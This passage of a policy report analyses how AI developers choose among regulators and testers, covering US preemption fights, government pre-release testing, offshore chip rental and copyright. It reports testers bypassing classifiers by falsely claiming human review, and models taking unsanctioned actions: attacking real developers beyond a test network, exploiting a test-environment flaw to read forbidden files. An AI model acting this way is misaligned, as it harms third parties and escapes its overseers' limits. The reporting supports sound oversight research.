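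The moat argument is weaker if the fuller duties keep their $500 million threshold, since a startup below it would not have to pay. OpenAI's larger rivals would, which suggests that OpenAI may instead have wanted them to bear the same costs it did. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $50 million a year, and a developer that monitors alone also loses $200 million in business to rivals that release models sooner. Monitoring voluntarily then costs $250 million, but only $50 million if a law makes every large developer do it. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had good reason to want such a law. A company that sincerely wanted the safeguards could make the same calculation, so this doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted out of concern or self-interest.

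OpenAI changed its preferred rules more than its preferred forum. In 2025 it wanted federal and international frameworks to count in California. In 2026 it wanted states to pass matching laws that Congress would then adopt for the whole country, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In July, Lehane warned against "policy creep" and said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts (2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). By September, he was endorsing state bills that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place" (2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He still wanted Congress to write a national standard.

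OpenAI's June blueprint would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and add a mandatory CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. The framework would be stricter than anything in US law today, but more lenient than the plan Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release, as Khan points out.

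Khan's main concern is that Congress could preempt working state laws before anything is ready to replace them. Congress can do this in one sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for some of the risks in the blueprint, such as loss of control. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the proposal as trading federal duties for preemption, and thinks the deal could be acceptable if the details are good.

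### The fight over preemption

The White House and much of the technology industry had first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering much in return. A coalition of technology companies wanted Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but on 2 December 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

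President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* reports that the order also tells two presidential advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions such as for child safety and states' own purchases of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) judged from a draft that the approach would be far weaker than legislation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

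On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of the year, the law firm Proskauer reported. The administration argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, so states should not regulate it. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

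In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The freeze would have applied to state rules that specifically target the development of AI models, but not to general state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the freeze would have reached beyond safety to block a California law on disclosing training data, and that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt at a federal framework so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and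 somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's law gives them one, so a broad reading of the preemption clause could leave employees with less protection than they have now.

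The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard could follow. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse. The president wants a minimal standard and can veto a strict bill, while Democrats will be able to block a weak one. SB 53 therefore remains in force for now, and the RAISE Act should take effect on schedule.

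### Federal floors and federal ceilings

The word "preemption" can obscure the most important choice in these bills. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. A federal ceiling sets the standard and forbids states to exceed it. Suppose California requires incident reports within 15 days, another state requires them within three, and Congress settles on ten:

| | Deadline in California | Deadline in the other state |
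|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | 15 days | 3 days |
| Federal floor | 10 days | 3 days |
| Federal ceiling | 10 days | 10 days |
| State laws blocked, no federal rule | None | None |

Both the floor and the ceiling make California's deadline stricter. They differ in the other state, where only the ceiling weakens the rule. If f is the strictness of the federal rule and s₁ to sₙ are those of the states, a developer that operates in every state must meet:

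Floor: max(f, s₁, …, sₙ)

Ceiling: f

A federal ceiling that matches the strictest state law would not weaken any existing protections at first, and it would give developers the single set of rules they say they want. But it would later stop states from acting on new dangers that their laws don't cover. In August 2026 OpenAI found such a gap in a law less than eight months old. Under a ceiling, only Congress or a federal agency it had authorized could have closed that gap.

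Supporters of a ceiling can reply that a floor lets one large state set policy for the whole country, since developers rarely build a separate model for each state. They can also point out that California uses a ceiling itself. SB 53 preempts any rule adopted by a Californian city or county since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state evidently agrees that such rules should be uniform within its borders, though it disagrees with the White House about whether they should be uniform across the country.

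### When lobbying becomes forum shopping

The term "forum shopping" is more useful if it is limited to companies that want to choose which regime applies to them. If it covered every request for a different regulator, it would include most lobbying. A developer that asks Congress to put it and all its competitors under one federal law would have no choice of regime in the United States if it succeeded. Such a request, which Congress may refuse, is ordinary politics even if the developer expects Congress to be more sympathetic than California.

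OpenAI's August 2025 letter was different because it asked California to let each developer choose whether to comply through the state, Brussels or CAISI. On the four questions, the options clearly differed in strictness, and OpenAI asked to use lighter ones. But California never created that choice, so the letter was at most an attempt at forum shopping. The evidence on motive is mixed. Avoiding duplication is a believable reason for wanting the Code to count, but OpenAI had no comparable reason for wanting a CAISI agreement to replace duties that the agreement did not contain.

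The campaign for preemption is political activity rather than forum shopping, but it can produce the same result. If Congress blocks state laws and puts nothing in their place, every developer gets the lightest possible regime without having to choose it. The Next Web reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the *Guardian* that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's blueprint at least puts preemption after the federal framework. A company that wants uniform rules can accept that order, but one that wants to avoid rules would prefer preemption first.

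## Which government tests a model, and when

OpenAI's letter to California treated an agreement with CAISI as a possible substitute for state duties. Such an agreement lets federal staff examine a model before its public release, and UK AISI does similar work in Britain. Neither body can compel a developer to take part, so in principle a developer can choose which government examines its models, or refuse them all. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, which had recently reported alarming behaviour by an earlier version. Reports later emerged that the White House had asked for American tests to come first, though the release had initially looked like a developer dropping an inconvenient tester.

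### What a test before release involves

Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on. These include training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, that block harmful questions and answers. A tester with only this version could not tell whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or merely refused to use it, so testers also ask for versions without safeguards.

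Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies unusually deep access. They received models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores during testing, which helped them refine their attacks. They got past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the one flaw.

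Anthropic concluded that testers find more complex flaws when they work with a developer over a long period, so time matters as much as access. The developer decides how long UK AISI gets. A US executive order of June 2026 comes closest to setting a standard period. It provides for up to 30 days of government access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

The bodies also test for different things. CAISI concentrates on abilities that matter to national security. UK AISI tests hacking and safeguards too, but it also studies loss of control. For example, it has tested whether early versions of two Claude models would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used them for that work.

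| Body | How it gets a model | Main areas | Who sees the results | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer volunteers it | Hacking, safeguards, loss of control | The developer and the UK government; UK AISI publishes some reports | No |
| CAISI | Agreement with the developer | National security | The developer and federal agencies | No |
| AI Office | Legal powers under the AI Act | Severe risks from the most capable models | The European Commission | It can restrict or recall a model, but does not routinely test before release |
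| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Negotiation with the developer | Cybersecurity | The Commission did not say when it announced the tests | No |

A developer may still postpone a release because of what UK AISI or CAISI finds, but that is the developer's decision.

### CAISI's agreements and the classified tests

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing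 can take place in classified facilities. Neither announcement named Meta, which had refused the EU Code.

President Trump's order of 2 June created a second route. It works as follows, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. National security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
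3. If it does, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of other customers.

The White House completed the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or clearance before release. The White House chose not to publish the framework, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

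The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes a check by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. The secrecy also makes forum shopping harder to detect, since outsiders can't tell whether the American test is stricter than the British one.

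### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | UK AISI publishes its test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| 5 May | CAISI announces three more agreements |
| 25–28 July | UK AISI tests seven models; Mythos 5 targets real people |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, without a UK test |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a UK test |
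| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 12 October | The UK government announces that its access will continue |
| 23 October | UK AISI publishes a critical study of Mythos 5 |

Anthropic had given UK AISI its most capable hacking model as recently as the spring. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI made 122 test runs on two imitation corporate networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, went beyond the imitation networks and targeted real software developers.

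Five weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable US organisations had been given access. According to the report, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic gave no public reason. Its launch announcement had described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

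The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few days earlier. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that British officials privately feared the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

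On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request also covered these models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

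On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" UK AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

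### How the EU got access

The EU negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos 5. On 10 September a Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The talks with Anthropic took months, and access came three months after the company had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

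The EU had to negotiate even though the AI Office can demand access to a model by law, but that power applies only to models the AI Act covers. The law firm CMS pointed out in April, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, that it was unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that its developer blocked in the EU, even if someone used the model to hack computers there. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only in August, when the talks over Mythos 5 were already under way.

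### Where matters stand in December

CAISI's agreements and the classified framework give the US government the strongest position of any government, although both are voluntary. UK AISI's access depends on the October understanding, which the White House could reverse again. ENISA has had to obtain access from each developer separately.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, in November. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, includes a section on tests by METR, a private evaluation group, according to the contents listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A private group's report is no substitute for a government test, and Narayan's assurance in October does not establish that UK AISI saw Mythos 5.2 before its release.

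### Did Anthropic avoid a tester, or did Washington stop it?

Suspicion of Anthropic rests mainly on timing. UK AISI had caught Mythos 5 targeting real people, the incident became public in August, and the next Mythos model did not go to UK AISI. A company in that position has a reason to prefer a tester that publishes less.

OpenAI's behaviour counts against this explanation. UK AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, yet OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later. Anthropic also published unflattering findings itself. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. But a company that publishes its own findings can choose the wording and rate the incident as minor, which it cannot do with UK AISI's reports.

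Pressure from Washington explains more of what happened. The launch announcement mentioned coordination with the US government. ENISA, which had not embarrassed Anthropic, did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The White House official described a policy that would have kept the model from UK AISI. As soon as the administration relented, Britain announced that its access would continue.

GPT-6 Astra also doesn't fit this explanation if the policy covered every new frontier model, because UK AISI tested it before its release. The US government may have finished its own tests of Astra first, which would fit the policy, but it has not published the dates. When the White House first asked Anthropic is also unclear, because the report appeared more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released.

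Both explanations can be partly true, since a company already annoyed with a tester would not have fought hard against a request to exclude it. But on the evidence so far, the American request is the best explanation. If Anthropic later refused a tester without any objection from Washington, that would be much stronger evidence of forum shopping.

The request was not legally binding, so Anthropic could have ignored it. That would have been risky, because in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models for almost three weeks, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic therefore had much less choice in practice than it had legally, so the answer to the first of the four questions is only a qualified yes.

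### How testing in sequence discourages a second test

A rule that one government must go first can also give a developer a commercial reason to skip the other. Suppose US tests take a days and UK tests take b days. If both governments test at once, the developer waits for the slower one. If they take turns, it waits for both:

At once: max(a, b)

In turn: a + b

Running two governments' tests one after the other, rather than at the same time, lengthens the wait by the length of the shorter test. If the US test takes 30 days and the UK test takes 20, the wait grows from 30 days to 50. Each day of delay might cost the developer $5 million in sales, so the extra 20 days would cost $100 million. The UK test would add almost no cost if it ran alongside the US test, because it would not extend the wait.

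A developer with no objection to UK AISI might skip its test to save money, and an outsider could easily mistake this for an attempt to avoid a strict tester. The developer could instead release the model after the American test and let UK AISI examine it later, but UK AISI would then find any flaws only after customers, including criminals, had started using the model.

### What voluntary access lets a developer do

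Because access is voluntary, the developer decides which version a tester gets and when. Anthropic cooperated generously in 2025 but had no obligation to offer as much the following year. ENISA received Mythos 5 only after the model's successor was out. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent testing.

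A British law could make testing compulsory, but one that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, argues that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

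A tester that relies on goodwill might also soften its criticism to keep its access, but the one good test of this suggests that UK AISI did not. On 23 October, 11 days after the UK government announced that its access would continue, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

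UK AISI evidently did not keep quiet about Anthropic's model, even though it had just seen how easily it could lose access. No government tester is known to have toned down a report to please a developer, but this is weak evidence that none has, because only the tester and perhaps the developer would know what an earlier draft contained.

Refusals are even harder to see. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because people familiar with the matter spoke to the *Financial Times*. Readers cannot tell from CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations how many models developers have kept from it. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to describe the part outside evaluators played in their risk assessments. A reader might notice that a description omits UK AISI, but could not tell whether the developer refused, the testers were busy or the White House objected.

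### Joint tests and recognition

An AI developer that shares a model with several testers can fix a flaw that any one of them finds, so each extra tester lowers the chance of missing it. Trying several ethics boards has the opposite effect, because each extra board raises the chance of a wrongful approval. Suppose American testers have a 60 percent chance of finding a certain flaw and British testers, working independently, have a 50 percent chance. The chance that both miss it is 20 percent, which doubles to 40 percent without the British test. The loss could be larger in practice, because UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher.

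In late 2024, the two governments' institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. In 2025, both institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers, each under its own agreement with the company.

Wider cooperation began in November 2024, when nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download, for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Later exercises added more languages and tested AI agents. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, since small differences in how two institutes run the same test can change the score. They were not used to decide whether a new model was safe to release.

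None of this amounts to one government recognizing another's tests. UK AISI and CAISI do not certify that a model has passed, so neither has a certificate that the other could accept in place of its own test. The White House wanted an American test before the British one, but did not offer to share the results so that Britain could skip its own. A developer can show the AI Office a British or American report as evidence, but the AI Act does not require the office to accept it.

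Without recognition of test results, finding a lenient government tester doesn't exempt a developer from anyone's rules, so developers have less to gain from forum shopping. A developer can still benefit from avoiding a strict tester if that keeps a serious flaw from becoming public or delaying a release.

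## Moving the training, the chips or the company

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can also move some or all of its business elsewhere. Training is the easiest part to move, because a company can rent computers abroad without sending anybody there. Moving advanced chips often requires a licence, and moving a whole company requires the cooperation of investors, staff and at least two governments.

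### Where the copying happens

Copyright law is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. Training a model involves copying huge numbers of works onto the computers that process them. A developer can therefore influence which copyright law applies by choosing where those computers are.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying millions of its photographs. Britain's copyright exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so Getty would have had a strong claim if the copying had taken place there. But Getty dropped the claim during the trial in 2025, conceding that it had too little evidence that the model was trained or developed in Britain, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. It also dropped a claim about the model's output,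 because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

Getty's claim of secondary infringement remained. British law forbids a company to import or deal in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the court had agreed, developers could no longer have avoided British copyright law by training a model abroad and then offering it in Britain.

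The High Court rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, like software, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty won only on a few old trademark infringements. On 16 December, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Tobitt (2025) reported that the judge who granted permission said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The appeal was still pending in May 2026.

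A Munich court reached a different result a week after the London judgment. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce them almost word for word. If other courts follow this ruling, a developer could infringe copyright wherever it distributes such a model, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

Stability's case is not a proven example of forum shopping. The company could choose where to train, and some of the available laws were stricter than others, but Getty did not show that copyright was the reason for the choice. A start-up that rents thousands of chips usually trains where a cloud company has them.

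### Japan, Singapore and the EU's reply

Two countries have copyright exceptions that would suit a developer looking for a place to train models. Japan's, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work for data analysis, including for commercial purposes, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. The copyright owner cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, for example by copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis.

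Singapore's exception dates from 2021 and also covers commercial use. The developer must have lawful access to the works, which rules out bypassing a paywall. Contracts cannot override the exception, so a website's terms of use cannot forbid the analysis.

Despite these laws, few if any frontier developers appear to have moved their training to either country for copyright reasons. US developers have mostly trained at home and argued in court that American "fair use" permits training on copyrighted work. The savings from a friendlier copyright law may be smaller than the cost of finding enough chips and electricity in Japan or Singapore.

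The EU tried to make the place of training irrelevant. EU law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires every developer on the EU market to have a copyright policy that covers these opt-outs. The Act's preamble says this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

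Suppose a Paris newspaper's website carries a machine-readable notice refusing copying, and a developer copies its articles in Tokyo. The copying may be lawful in Japan, and the newspaper would struggle to sue in France over copying done abroad. But if the developer sells the model in France and has no policy for respecting such notices, the AI Office can fine it under the AI Act.

It is uncertain whether this would survive a legal challenge. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The binding article requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that this law does not govern copying in Japan. The Commission's stronger argument is that the article specifically mentions the refusals, and that respecting them is a condition for selling in the EU, much like a safety rule for imported toys. Even if the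 Commission won, only the AI Office could enforce the duty, so the duty would not get the newspaper any compensation.

OpenAI also warned of regulatory arbitrage in its response to Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024. The warning was credible as a prediction about training, and the outcome of Getty's claim supports it, since a developer can train abroad under looser rules and still serve British customers. It also suited OpenAI, which wanted Britain to adopt a broad copyright exception. A rule like the EU's would be another way to remove the advantage of training elsewhere.

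### Nvidia chips that never entered China

Chinese developers have used foreign computers on a far larger scale, but to get around US export controls rather than copyright law. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 it generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A developer in Beijing could therefore send data to a Malaysian data centre that had lawfully bought Nvidia chips, and receive a finished model without importing any chips.

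Data centre staff described the usual compromise as "train abroad, run at home", according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Developers did the demanding work of training in foreign data centres and ran the finished models on weaker chips in China. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300.

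Unlike renting, smuggling chips into China and buying them through a subsidiary abroad were already unlawful without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS (2026) said in guidance of 31 May that shipments to companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever the chips went, and a spokesperson said the requirement dated from 2023.

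Renting chips abroad became a political issue after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that rivalled leading American models in several tests. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US controls. In August BIS began reviewing how Chinese companies lawfully rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By 12 November these companies were hurrying to rent more chips before the rules changed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

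Of all the AI cases, offshore rental comes closest to a yes on all four questions. Chinese developers had a lawful choice of location, US rules were much looser on rented chips than on imported ones, and they took the looser option. Training models abroad while running them at home is good evidence of motive, because a company looking mainly for cheap electricity or foreign customers would have had as much reason to run its models abroad as to train them there. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* gives contrary evidence, reporting that Moonshot was mainly interested in capacity for running models.

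### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the chip ban, BIS (2026) said when announcing it. It still does not treat renting as an export. Instead, it makes the data centre's supply of chips depend on who its customers are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

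1. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies.
2. Those companies are the ones that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
3. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot split one training run between two buildings to stay below the limit.
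4. A change of use counts too. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian banks may need a licence before it rents them to Moonshot.
5. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies.

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip first sold in 2022, scores about 15,824 points:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

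DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same score as the H100 but slower connections. That cluster scores about 32 million points, nearly three times the limit. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. With the 758 chips the limit allows, it would have taken about five months, and newer models such as Kimi K3 need far more computing power than V3 did. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and small models, but not for frontier models.

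BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert them, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies with a US parent can qualify for an exemption.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but one source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

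These expectations come from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect, and they describe a complete loss of access that may not happen, because BIS can grant licences and some data centres may not ask who their customers are. Z.AI was also behind schedule before the rule, partly because US developers had become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. But data centres that rent out chips seem to expect less Chinese demand. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October.

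One possible weakness of the rule is that it depends partly on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that moved its ultimate parent to another country would no longer meet the headquarters test. BIS expects data centres to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so they should detect a head office in Dubai that exists only on paper. A company that really moved its management and owners might escape the rule, but China's government has its own means of stopping such a move.

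### Manus in Singapore

Manus, an AI agent that Chinese founders built in China, became famous in March 2025. That spring the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company behind it. The US Treasury then asked whether the deal fell under new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. By the summer the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore, dismissed most of its staff in China and relocated about 40 engineers.

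In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more, and the move seemed to have worked. But within weeks China's commerce ministry began to review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April 2026 the country's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

Manus had a real choice about where to be based. The Treasury's inquiry gave it a strong reason to change its nationality, and it could also hire foreign staff and reach foreign customers more easily from Singapore. It was unusually well placed to move because it built its agent on other companies' models and had no giant data centres to leave behind. Moonshot, which trains its own models in China and abroad, would find the same move much harder. Moving Manus's staff and head office did not, however, put its technology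 beyond the reach of the government it had left.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

American developers have so far talked about leaving more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company opened its Dublin office that year.

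In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California as a last resort if the state blocked its restructuring. OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to convert its business into a more ordinary company, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge. The discussions concerned this plan, although the report is often mentioned alongside the fight over SB 53. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

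The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October. California's attorney general said OpenAI had promised, among other concessions, to stay in the state. Altman wrote that he had told the attorney general OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The reports therefore show that executives discussed leaving, but not that they threatened to. California still had enough leverage to get OpenAI to promise to stay.

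Moving from San Francisco to Texas would have changed OpenAI's taxes but done little to free it from AI safety rules, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act depends on where a developer has its head office.

### The order of 12 June 2026

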